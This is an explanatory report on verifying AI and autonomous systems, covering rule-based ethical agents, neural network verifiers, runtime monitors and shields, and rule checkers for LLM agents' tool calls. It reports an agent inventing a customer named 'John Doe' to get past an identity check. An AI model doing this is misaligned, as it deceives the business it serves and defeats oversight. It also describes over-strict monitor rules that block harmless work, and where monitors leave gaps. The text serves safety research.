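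Their approach gives the agent an ethical policy, which *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes as a finite set of ranked principles, with ties allowed. Ethan, an agent that works this way, uses its policy to choose between plans. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that a separate planner supplies these plans, each with a note of the principles it would break.

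The researchers proved that the agent breaks a principle only when every other option is worse. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), the result is that the agent never carries out a plan it knows is unethical if it has an ethical one, and otherwise chooses the least unethical plan.

For an emergency landing, the checker tried every combination of available sites. Three possible sites, such as an empty field, a field crossed by power lines and a public road, give eight combinations. In the two where both the road and the empty field are available, the agent must not choose the road. The checker confirmed that the aircraft would land on a public road only if no empty field was available.

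A ranking of principles does not settle every choice between plans. One plan might break two minor principles and another a single serious one. The agent in *Specifying Agent Ethics* prefers plans that break the fewest principles "both in number and in gravity", but the plan that breaks fewer principles may break a more serious one, so somebody has to decide whether number or gravity comes first. That decision can matter as much as the ranking. If the agent always compares the most serious breaches first, and protecting people ranks above protecting buildings, it would accept damage to any number of buildings to avoid a slight risk to one person.

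The proof also doesn't show whether the ranking is right. Arkoudas and colleagues proposed testing that with an "ethical Turing test", which compares the machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation of Risk-Based Ethical Decision Making Models* (2025) describes this proposal and offers its own method based on Petri nets, which are diagrams with precise mathematical rules. Comparing the machine with one ethicist has the same weakness as comparing it with one doctor, since another might choose differently. But a written ranking makes the disagreement easier to find, because two ethicists who differ about the landing can point to the principles they would swap, which they could not do with a neural network.

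### Where the proofs run out

Faulty sensors are the most obvious weakness. If the delivery robot's camera wrongly reports a clear road at one crossing in 10,000, and the robot makes 200 crossings a day, it will drive in front of a vehicle about once every 50 days. The proof will still be valid, because it shows only that the robot never crosses unless it believes the road is clear.

Probabilities can help to close this gap. Dennis and colleagues would like to prove results that allow for such errors, for example that if an agent's sensors and actions are each reliable 98% of the time, then in 97% of cases it will never come to believe that it is in a bad state. *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (2016) takes a step in this direction for a drone. It uses small simulations to estimate numbers for the drone's actions and puts them into a model checker that handles probabilities.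 The result depends on the accuracy of these estimates, so a simulation that leaves out fog will make the camera seem more reliable than it is.

The number of states also grows very quickly. Faster computers help, but each extra yes-or-no belief can double the work. With 10 such beliefs, an agent can receive 1,024 combinations of information at each step, and with 20, more than a million. For the satellites, allowing three thrusters to fail instead of none raised the number of states from 33 to 16,609. The researchers could not include failures in all three thrusters when checking the stronger property, that the satellite repairs itself and holds its position, because the calculation became too large.

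Engineers can reduce the number of states in a model by leaving out information that seems irrelevant, but they may be wrong about what is relevant. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) calls the difference between engineers' models and the real world the "reality gap", and says the operating environment is arguably the biggest external challenge for verification.

Many rules are too vague to translate. The Rules of the Air run to about 15,000 words, and Webster and colleagues found them imprecise and ambiguous. Some rules depend on what is likely or what another pilot expects. The researchers deliberately began with clear rules, so their success is weak evidence about the vaguer ones. They also combined ground signals, traffic patterns and a controller's instructions into one belief, "told otherwise", which leaves other software to decide whether anyone has told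 the aircraft anything. Translating rules can still be worthwhile because it can reveal where two of them contradict each other.

### When a language model makes the decisions

All these methods need a list of beliefs and plans that a checker can read, and a language model doesn't have one. It can write "the customer has shown proof of purchase" before it pays a refund, but the experiments on explanations showed that this may not be why it paid. So the B in □(A pay → B proof) doesn't reliably refer to anything in the model.

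Luckcuck advises engineers to use explicit rules for high-level decisions in safety-critical systems, and to keep neural networks for tasks that are hard to describe in rules, such as recognising objects. Today's AI agents often do the opposite, with a neural network deciding what to do and conventional software carrying it out. This design is attractive because a language model can attempt a request that nobody foresaw, whereas someone has to write every plan of a rational agent in advance. Mathematicians can prove some properties of neural networks directly, but they can't yet prove anything like "this agent follows the refund policy".

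A compromise is to have the language model write a plan and check the plan before anything happens. For a refund, the model might propose to look up the order, pay the customer and then confirm the customer's identity. If the model writes these steps in a formal language, a checker can compare them with the rule that the identity check must come before any payment. The checker would reject this plan and return the counterexample, and the model could then reorder the steps. If the plan has branches, such as asking for a photograph when the customer reports damage, the checker can follow each one.

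Dennis and colleagues had already suggested that agents could use such checks themselves to find out whether a new plan would violate their safety constraints. Ethan separates the program that proposes plans from the one that chooses between them, so a language model could replace the planner without affecting the proof about the choice. But that proof assumes that each plan is correctly labelled with the principles it would break. If the language model also writes the labels and omits a principle, Ethan can approve a dangerous plan.

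A checked plan can also fail because the company's policy was translated into logic incorrectly. If a language model does the translation, the plan may pass a check against the wrong rule. For example, "refund within 30 days" could mean 30 days from the order or from the delivery, and a checker will accept either version. A person who knows the policy should therefore review the translation, which is practical for a dozen fixed rules but not for new ones written for every request.

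The agent must also follow the plan it wrote. If it can depart from it partway through, the proof covers only the original plan, so the software that runs the plan has to block any other action or send the new plan back to the checker. The steps must be specific too. A checker can compare "Pay 40 euros to the original card" with a rule, but "Resolve the complaint" leaves the real decisions to the language model after the check is over.

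## What can be proved when the decision comes from a neural network?

A model checker can go through the beliefs and plans of a rational agent, but a neural network has neither. It turns numbers into other numbers. A camera image goes in as brightness values, for example, and a score for each possible action comes out. People can still prove some things about such a network. They choose a region of inputs, such as every image that differs from a given photograph by at most one shade per pixel. They also choose a property of the output, such as "the score for 'stop sign' is the highest". Then they try to prove:

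for every input x in the region, the output f(x) has the property

Testing a million of those images wouldn't settle the question, because the region contains far more than a million.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Many networks consist largely of simple units called ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. Here is a network with one input, two ReLUs and one output:

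y = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

Suppose we want to prove that y is never negative when x is between 0 and 1. The method that takes the least computation is to work out the range of each part separately. The first ReLU outputs between 0 and 1, and the second between 0 and 0.5, so y must lie between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1. This range includes negative numbers, so the proof fails. But the property may still be true, because the first ReLU can't output 0 while the second outputs 0.5. The second outputs 0.5 only when x is 1, and the first then outputs 1.

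We can get a better bound by keeping x in the formulas and replacing each bent ReLU with a straight line. Between 0 and 1, the first ReLU is never below 0.25(2x − 1), and the second is never above 0.5x. So:

y ≥ 0.25(2x − 1) − 0.5x = −0.25

That is closer, but still not enough, and no other pair of straight lines does better. The next step is to split the region at x = 0.5, where both ReLUs switch on:

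- From 0 to 0.5, both ReLUs output zero, so y = 0.
- From 0.5 to 1, both leave their inputs unchanged, so y = (2x − 1) − (x − 0.5) = x − 0.5, which is never negative here.

The two cases cover every x, so the property holds.

### Bounding and splitting

Modern verifiers automate this procedure, which is called branch and bound:

1. Search for an input that breaks the property. If there is one, report it as a counterexample.
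2. Calculate bounds on the output over the whole region. If they are tight enough, the property is proved.
3. Otherwise, split the region, or pick one ReLU and treat "on" and "off" as separate cases. Then repeat the steps for each part.

Each ReLU that could be on or off can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 of them could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In practice a verifier doesn't have to check most of them, because fixing one ReLU as on or off tightens the bounds on the others, which often shows which state they must be in.

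No known verification method is fast for every network because networks can encode logic puzzles, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) show in *Reluplex*. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Many pieces like this can be combined into a network that reaches a certain output only if a puzzle with thousands of either-or conditions has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and no known method can do that.

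According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), verifiers for large networks are typically sound but incomplete: any property they prove does hold, but they sometimes return no answer.

### The aircraft networks

The classic example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It uses the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft to recommend that its own aircraft carry on ("clear of conflict") or make a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks as a prototype replacement, which together need less than 3 megabytes.

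Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can still go wrong between the points that a simulation covers. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of the networks, each of which has 300 ReLUs. Their program, Reluplex, extends a standard method for solving linear inequalities. It lets ReLUs hold wrong values temporarily, repairs them one at a time, and splits only on those that keep needing repair. These are some of the results:

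| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | Proved for all |
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores better than a fixed threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
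| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| If the aircraft are far apart in height, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| If they are far apart in height and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

The 41 proofs in the second row took nearly 110 hours and 1.5 million splits. The 35 networks in the third row tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may keep recommending a turn after the danger has passed. The researchers decided that this behaviour was acceptable, so the fault lay in the property, which is a matter for validation. The counterexample in the last row showed a real disagreement between the network and the original table, and the researchers planned to retrain the network to correct it.

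Katz and colleagues also tested how far the inputs could change without changing the advice. For one set of inputs, they proved that changing each input by up to 0.025 never changed the advice, but they found a change within 0.05 that did. Larger changes take much longer to check. For another set of inputs, the proof took six seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

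All these proofs have a small gap, because Reluplex rounds its numbers to save time. Katz and colleagues kept the rounding errors small but acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

### From one piece of advice to a whole encounter

Even if each piece of advice is proved sensible, the aircraft could still collide, because every turn changes the situation in which the network gives its next advice. Katz and colleagues left open whether a series of sensible turns would avoid a collision. Answering that requires a closed-loop analysis, which examines the network together with the motion of whatever it controls.

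A simple example is a robot that must stay at least one metre from a wall. When it is d metres away, a network with one ReLU moves it forward by ReLU(0.5d − 0.5) metres. If d is at least 1, the new distance is:

d − (0.5d − 0.5) = 0.5d + 0.5

This is also at least 1, so the next step is safe, and so is every later one. But the proof assumes that the robot moves exactly the distance the network outputs. If a wet floor makes the robot slide three times that distance, it will hit the wall from 3 metres away, even though the network's output is the same.

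In 2022 Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran published a closed-loop analysis of the ACAS Xu prototype. They found encounters that ended in a collision even with perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed all advice immediately, and another aircraft that flew straight. The prototype as a whole was therefore unsafe, although the earlier proofs about single pieces of advice remained valid.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

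Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how well 13 tools answered 3,373 queries about networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results varied a great deal between tasks:

| Task | Parameters per network | Queries | Answered by the winner |
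|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Classifying photographs with a large older network | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| Classifying small images into 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 80% |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 80% |
| Classifying small images with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 61.5% |

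(Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.)

On ACAS Xu, three tools answered all 186 queries, including the five that Reluplex had failed to answer, with a limit of about two minutes per query. The overall figure of 94% is a weaker guide to neural networks in general, because nearly a third of the queries concern the tiny sentence classifiers. Without them, the winner's share is 91%. The people who propose the tasks also choose which queries to include, and often leave out the easy ones.

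Some answers are counterexamples rather than proofs. On the traffic signs, no tool proved anything, and the winner found 36 counterexamples, each a small change to the pixels that makes the network misread the sign.

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on its type as well as its size. The winner answered every query about the network with 138 million parameters, though some of those queries allowed only one pixel to change. It did much worse on transformers nearly 2,000 times smaller. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder to bound because they contain more kinds of curved function than a network of ReLUs. The competition's transformers have only two or three layers because their designers shrank them to make them easier to verify. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries. That result is doubtful, because ten of ACT's answers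 on other tasks were wrong or unsupported, and the transformer task contains few false properties that could expose such mistakes.

Engineers can make proofs easier by training a network with verification in mind. One such image classifier in the competition gets 84% of its test images right. For 66% of the images, a verifier can prove that the answer is right and stays right when every colour value changes by up to 2/255. Guaranteeing answers against larger changes greatly reduces ordinary accuracy. A similar network trained for changes of up to 8/255 gets only 57% of the images right, and a verifier can prove that the answer stays right for 35%.

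The competition also includes some closed-loop problems, though with very small networks. In one task, a network marks certain states of a machine as safe. The verifier has to check whether every marked state obeys the safety limits and whether the controller always moves the machine from one marked state to another. If both are true, the machine stays safe forever, by the same reasoning as for the robot and the wall. The winner answered all 12 queries in this task, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. It also answered all 80 queries about whether a drone's controller keeps it stable, but those queries use another small network to model the drone's motion, so the proofs apply to that model rather than to the drone itself.

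### Why language models are out of reach

An agent that handles refunds may run on a language model far larger than any of these transformers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends proofs to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The proofs cover how much weight the model's first two layers give to each earlier piece of text, known as attention, when the inputs vary slightly around five samples. They don't establish which word the model will write next.

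Models that read text are also hard to verify because they have so many possible inputs. Ten tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 can be combined in about 10⁴⁷ ways, and a customer's email is much longer than ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model may have to try every input. It argues that practical verification needs inputs with a structure the verifier can use, such as sentences that follow a fixed grammar. An agent that accepted only "refund order" followed by a number would be easier to verify, but customers could no longer explain a problem in their own words.

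For images, engineers check that small changes to the input don't change the answer, since a slightly darker photograph of a stop sign still shows a stop sign. They can't simply apply the same check to text, because adding "not" to "I have received my parcel" should change what a refund agent does. One proposal is to limit how much any small change in the input can affect the output. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that such limits would stop the model from focusing sharply on particular words, which it needs to do to follow exact procedures.

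The sentence classifiers in the competition show what can be proved at a small scale. They are meant as chatbot filters that recognise, for example, when somebody asks whether they are talking to a machine. The task starts with a question and many generated variants of it, with typing errors, different words or new phrasing. Another model turns each variant into 30 numbers, the coordinates of a point. The verifier has to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box that contains all these points. The winning verifier proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662.

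Neither result corresponds exactly to a claim about real sentences. A counterexample may be a set of 30 numbers that no real sentence produces, and a customer may phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The proof also doesn't cover the model that turns sentences into numbers.

Language models also make unclear specifications a bigger problem. There is no formula for "do what the user would want". Even "never reveal a customer's address" is hard to define, because a model could reveal the address in another language, by giving directions to the house or by spelling it backwards. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), a report on a series of workshops, calls the lack of clear and usable requirements a significant bottleneck for verifying autonomous systems. For language models, this lack may be a bigger obstacle than size, because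 even a perfect verifier would need a precise requirement to check the model against.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes a way to get guarantees for AI systems without a formula for everything people want. It combines three components:

- A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
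- A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model.

For an insulin pump, the world model would describe how a patient's blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise. The specification might be that blood sugar never falls dangerously low. The verifier might then show that the chance of it falling that low on any one day is below one in a million, provided the world model is right.

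The world model should include every effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. It can leave out the rest. The pump's model, for example, can omit the weather unless it affects the patient's blood sugar. The approach is attractive because the verifier could check each dose before the pump delivers it, so nobody would have to analyse the large network that proposed the dose.

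Critics doubt that the approach will work outside narrow settings. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs can at best guarantee a rough approximation of how an AI system will behave in the physical world, and only over short periods. Blood sugar is already hard to model. Proving the effects of an agent that can send emails would require a model of how people respond to them, and nobody has one accurate enough to support a proof.

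*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone doesn't show that a world model is safe to use, because errors in what it observes, remembers or predicts can lead to unsafe decisions. The danger grows when a system searches for the best plan. If the world model wrongly passes one plan in 1,000 as safe, a system that proposes a single plan will seldom encounter such an error, but one that compares 10,000 plans will encounter about ten. It may well choose one of them, because a plan that doesn't account for a real danger often looks cheaper or faster than a safe one.

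These objections are strong against a guarantee for a general-purpose agent, but much weaker against one for a pump, a lift or a power station, where engineers already have models they have tested for decades. Critics can also point to specific faults in a written model. If a doctor notices that the pump's model leaves out alcohol, the engineers can add it and run the verifier again.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) suggests that agents should learn world models that a program can analyse formally, and update them as they gain experience. It cites research in which the error of a simplified model can be measured, so a verifier could allow for it. The paper sets out a research agenda, not a working system.

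Verifiers have improved more tangibly, partly with the help of AI. Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, answered 3,108 queries, 56 fewer than the winner, and got none wrong. Bak and Doug Wehbe built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. If agents can write good verifiers this quickly, the shortage of specialists may matter less.

People then have to decide whether to trust a verifier that an AI agent wrote. Human-made verifiers have faults too, and even the winner got one answer wrong. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but most tools offer no comparable evidence when they claim to have proved a property. Ladner and colleagues therefore want future competitions to require independently checkable proofs. A small, simple program could then confirm each step, and people would need to trust only that program.

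## Can a simpler program keep its actions within safe limits?

The 50-euro limit on a refund agent holds whatever its language model does, because the payment software enforces it. Engineers call this approach runtime assurance. An unverified decision-maker, such as a neural network, proposes an action, and a simple, verified program called a runtime monitor checks the action before it is carried out. If the action would make breaking a limit unavoidable, a safe fallback replaces it.

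### A backup that takes over in time

Simplex is a standard design for runtime assurance in physical machines. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts: an unverified controller, a monitor, a verified backup controller, and decision logic that switches between the two controllers. In Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from hitting the ground, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up.

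*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the Simplex rule as a formula, which amounts to four steps repeated at short intervals:

1. The unverified controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the system would be in at the next interval.
3. If that state is in the safe set, the action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise, the backup acts instead.

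The safe set contains only states from which the backup can keep the system within its limits. Suppose a robot is moving towards a wall at 2 m/s, and its backup brakes at 2 m/s². It needs 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 metre to stop. The monitor checks every tenth of a second, and the robot travels 0.2 metres between checks. At 1.3 metres from the wall, the network outputs a command to keep going at 2 m/s. That would bring the robot to 1.1 metres, where it could still stop, so the monitor allows it. At 1.1 metres, the same command would bring it to 0.9 metres, which is too close to stop in time, so the backup brakes and the robot stops 10 centimetres from the wall.

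A system that starts in the safe set never leaves it, because at every interval either the proposed action or the backup keeps it there. This holds however bad the network's proposals are, so nobody has to analyse the network. But it depends on four assumptions:

- The sensors report the robot's position and speed correctly.
- The prediction is accurate or errs on the side of caution.
- The backup works from every state in the safe set, even on a wet floor.
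- The monitor and the switch act on time.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* also describes a version whose backup has not been verified. The system predicts where the backup would take it and always keeps the latest path it found to be safe, so the guarantee relies more on the prediction.

A weak backup restricts even an excellent controller. If the robot's backup could brake at only 1 m/s², the monitor would have to intervene about 2 metres from the wall, even if the network was about to steer safely round it. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this by preparing several backups for a mobile robot and choosing between them as conditions change. They also mention safety filters, which adjust the proposed action instead of switching to a backup. These filters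 can cause chattering, where commands jump rapidly back and forth.

### Shields for systems that learn

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, so it needs limits while it is still making mistakes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) proposes a program called a shield, which engineers derive from a safety rule and a model of the surroundings. The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or let the learner choose freely and replace only unsafe choices.

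*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a safe state as one from which some strategy keeps the system safe whatever the environment does. For example, a robot might move along a corridor of five squares with a staircase at square 5. The program that builds the shield first marks square 5 as unsafe. It then marks square 4, which is so slippery that the robot might slide down the stairs whatever it does there. Square 3 is safe because the robot can wait or go back. The shield therefore only has to forbid moving forward from square 3.

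With this shield, the robot never reaches the stairs, even if it tries actions at random. This guarantee depends on the engineers' model including everything that could happen. If square 3 is also slippery but the model leaves this out, the robot can fall.

Simplex needs one backup that works, whereas a shield leaves the learner every safe action but needs a model of how the surroundings respond to each action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates that model automatically for small grid worlds and computes the shield once, before training. It tests shields that allow different levels of risk. In one world, an adversary chases the learner. The shield is computed for the worst the adversary could do, so the learner can focus on its task instead of learning to escape by trial and error. A city street has no ready-made program that can generate its model, so someone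 would have to build one that covers every road user.

### How far behind the next car?

A monitor for a driverless car needs a precise definition of a safe distance. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed one as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. They work for Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. Like the cruise-control limits described earlier, RSS allows for the car in front braking as hard as it can. The smallest safe gap is:

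d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. The symbols mean:

- d: the smallest safe gap
- vᵣ: the speed of the rear car
- v_f: the speed of the front car
- ρ: the rear car's reaction time
- a: the rear car's greatest possible acceleration during that time
- b_min: the least braking that the rear car will then apply
- b_max: the hardest braking that the front car can apply

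The first two terms give the distance that the rear car covers before it reacts, on the assumption that it is speeding up. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 s, acceleration of up to 3 m/s², braking of at least 4 m/s² by the rear car and braking of at most 8 m/s² by the front car:

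d = 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 metres

At that speed, a car covers 43 metres in about 2.2 seconds, close to the two-second gap that the UK Highway Code recommends. A monitor could leave a driving network in full control while the gap was at least this long, and make the car brake when it became shorter.

The result depends heavily on the assumed braking:

| Rear car brakes at least | Front car brakes at most | Safe gap |
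|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 14 m |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 24 m |
| 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 35 m |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 43 m |
| 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| 3 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 62 m |

Critics object that the whole safety claim depends on these assumptions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to show that cars that follow RSS don't collide in the direction of travel, but no proof can guarantee that a car will brake at 4 m/s². If a wet road reduces the rear car's braking to 3 m/s², a car that keeps the 43-metre gap can hit the stationary car in front at about 39 km/h. Engineers could assume 3 m/s² instead, but the gap would then be 62 metres, and other drivers would probably keep pulling into it. Engineers also have to assume a braking limit for the front car, which another company may have built.

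The objection is right, but the formula is still useful because it makes the assumptions explicit, and a car can check some of them as it drives. *Slow Down, Move Over* uses its proof to derive monitors that check whether a simulated car moves as the model assumes. A real car could similarly compare its braking with the assumed figure and drop further back on a slippery road.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) notes that RSS guarantees zero accidents only if every car follows its rules. A car that keeps its distance can still be hit from behind. The paper also says that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a society accepts. The choice of braking figures helps to set that line, because it determines whether a car may follow at 24 metres or must stay 62 metres back.

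### Written rules for AI agents

AI agents act through tool calls, which are requests to other software, such as "refund order 118". Each call names a tool and gives the details, so a monitor can check it before the tool runs. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a simple language for writing the rules that a monitor enforces. Each rule specifies a trigger, a condition to check and a response. For example, before a bank transfer, if the recipient is not a family member, the agent must ask the user to confirm. Other responses are to stop the agent, run a fixed action or ask the language model to reconsider.

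Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec by giving a simulated household robot dangerous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop. The robot carried out up to 79% of these tasks without rules, depending on the type of hazard, and none once the rules were applied. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of these hazards, so the result shows that a monitor can stop dangers that the people who wrote its rules foresaw.

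Later systems check agents' actions against business policies, mostly on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, a newer version of the customer-service benchmark described earlier. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) translates the policies into Datalog, a logic language. Its rules can refer to earlier events, such as whether the agent has already looked up the reservation it wants to cancel. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) has a language model write the rules and then uses a conventional program to check that they can work. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines a monitor with a plan that a verifier checks before the agent acts.

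| Study and test | Rule-breaking, without → with the system | Tasks completed, without → with the system | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, household tasks | 0–79% of dangerous tasks carried out → 0% | 59% → 54% of safe tasks | About 1 ms per check |
| Palumbo and colleagues, airline | Not reported | 75% → 82% | Under 7% more time |
| Palumbo and colleagues, retail | Not reported | 86% → 87% | No more time |
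| Yu and colleagues, airline | 66% of changes to records → 3% | 39% → 48% | About 3 millionths of a second per check |
| Yu and colleagues, retail | 31% of changes to records → 7% | 52% → 50% | The same |
| He, Desai and colleagues, airline, Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% of tasks → 0% | 64% → 88% | 2.5 times the model cost |
| He, Desai and colleagues, long computer tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 | 44% of tasks → 0% | 30% → 19% | Under half the model cost |

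The studies used different models and counted violations differently, so comparing rows doesn't show which system is better. Small differences in success may also be due to chance, including both differences that Yu and colleagues found for single attempts.

The violation rate also depends on how people read the policy. Yu and colleagues, who work for a company, counted it as a violation when the agent made two changes after a single "yes" from the customer. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the violation rate on the airline tasks without the monitor falls from 66% to 37%. The monitored agent also made only a third as many changes on these tasks as the unmonitored one.

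A perfect score needs similarly careful interpretation, because He, Desai and colleagues counted violations of the same formal rules that their monitor enforces. A working monitor should therefore score 100% by design. They also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. The score shows that the monitor reliably enforces its rules, but not that those rules capture the whole policy.

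They also tested AgentSpec after translating their own rules into its format. With AgentSpec, 62% to 86% of airline tasks were free of violations, depending on the model, compared with 58% to 82% with no monitor. AgentSpec did much better in the household tests, but a rival team chose the rules and set-up for the airline tests.

### Why blocking an action can help

Agents completed more of the airline tasks with a monitor, though we might expect one to make them safer but less useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) attributes this to the benchmark's scoring, which compares the final records with the correct ones. An agent that wrongly cancels a booking usually can't recover, but if a monitor blocks the cancellation, the agent can still find the right action. Yu and colleagues report that four hand-written checks in that study raised GPT-4o mini's success rate on airline tasks from 29.6%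 to 42.0%.

When a monitor blocks an agent's action, the agent has to be capable enough to find another way to complete the task. Palumbo and colleagues tested three leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. On airline tasks where the monitor blocked at least one action, the success rate was 31 percentage points higher with the monitor than without it.

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found almost the opposite with two much smaller models. A checker caught up to 94% of the rule-breaking actions the agents proposed, but no set-up completed more than about 5% of tasks without a violation. After the checker blocked an action, the agents' recovery rate ranged from almost zero to about 21%. One agent without a checker invented a customer called John Doe to get past an identity check.

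Their checker was a language model, not a simple program, and it doubled or nearly tripled the amount of text the models had to process. Yu and colleagues compared their monitor with a language-model checker and found that conversations took 74% longer with the language model, with no significant difference in task success. When rules can be written precisely, a conventional program is the better checker.

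### Needless interventions

A monitor enforces a bad rule as strictly as a good one. Wang and colleagues asked a language model to write rules for the household robot, and one of them banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant. The model also wrote a rule for a car that made it stop suddenly whenever an obstacle was within five metres.

Hand-written rules also stop harmless actions. In a test of risky programming requests, Wang and colleagues' rules flagged 333 programs. The researchers inspected these and found that 58, about one in six, were harmless. The harmless share could be quite different in ordinary work, where most programs are harmless.

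Some faulty rules would stop an agent from working at all. In Yu and colleagues' study, the instruction to identify the customer before any action became a rule that blocked every tool, including the two needed to identify the customer, until the agent had done so. No conversation could have started under that rule. Without checks on the rules themselves, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not have worked.

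One subtler mistake was an airline rule that blocked passengers with basic tickets from changing cabin, even though the policy allows it. Yu and colleagues compared their system's refusals with a separate set of hand-written rules, and the two agreed on all 228 airline refusals. The hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so the comparison couldn't reveal it.

### When there is no safe fallback

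The robot approaching a wall can always brake, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a car that stops in the fast lane creates a new danger. For AI agents, the usual fallback is to block the tool call, which is safe only if doing nothing is safe. Suppose an agent changes a passenger's flight by cancelling the old booking and then making a new one. If the monitor allows the cancellation but blocks the new booking because it costs too much, the passenger has no ticket.

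One solution is to check the agent's plan before the first step, as described earlier. The verifier from He, Desai and colleagues also rejects plans that could get stuck halfway, and the plan shows the agent what it can do after a block. The monitor is still needed in case the agent departs from its plan. With GPT-5.4 mini, 20% of airline tasks still involved a violation until the researchers added the monitor. Planning also delays each reply, typically by 0.4 to 2.7 seconds, depending on the model. The verifier assumes that every tool works as described, so if a cancellation tool reports success but leaves the booking in place, the proof no longer applies.

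Driving monitors can miss the same kind of problem. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that they mainly check for immediate dangers such as collisions, not whether a command leaves the vehicle able to complete its journey. For example, an electric car could avoid every obstacle on a detour but run out of charge in a tunnel.

A monitor can also hand the decision to a person, as AgentSpec does with bank transfers, but that works only if the person has time to decide and doesn't approve requests automatically.

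### Harms that no rule describes

Twenty-one of the 40 violations that remained in Yu and colleagues' retail test broke two parts of the policy that their system had never turned into rules. Palumbo and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't cover unsafe actions that the policy permits. Adding rules helps only with gaps that someone has already noticed.

Monitors of tool calls also don't check what an agent tells people. If a refund agent wrongly tells a customer that the deadline for returns has passed, the customer loses the money, but the agent has made no tool call for the monitor to block.

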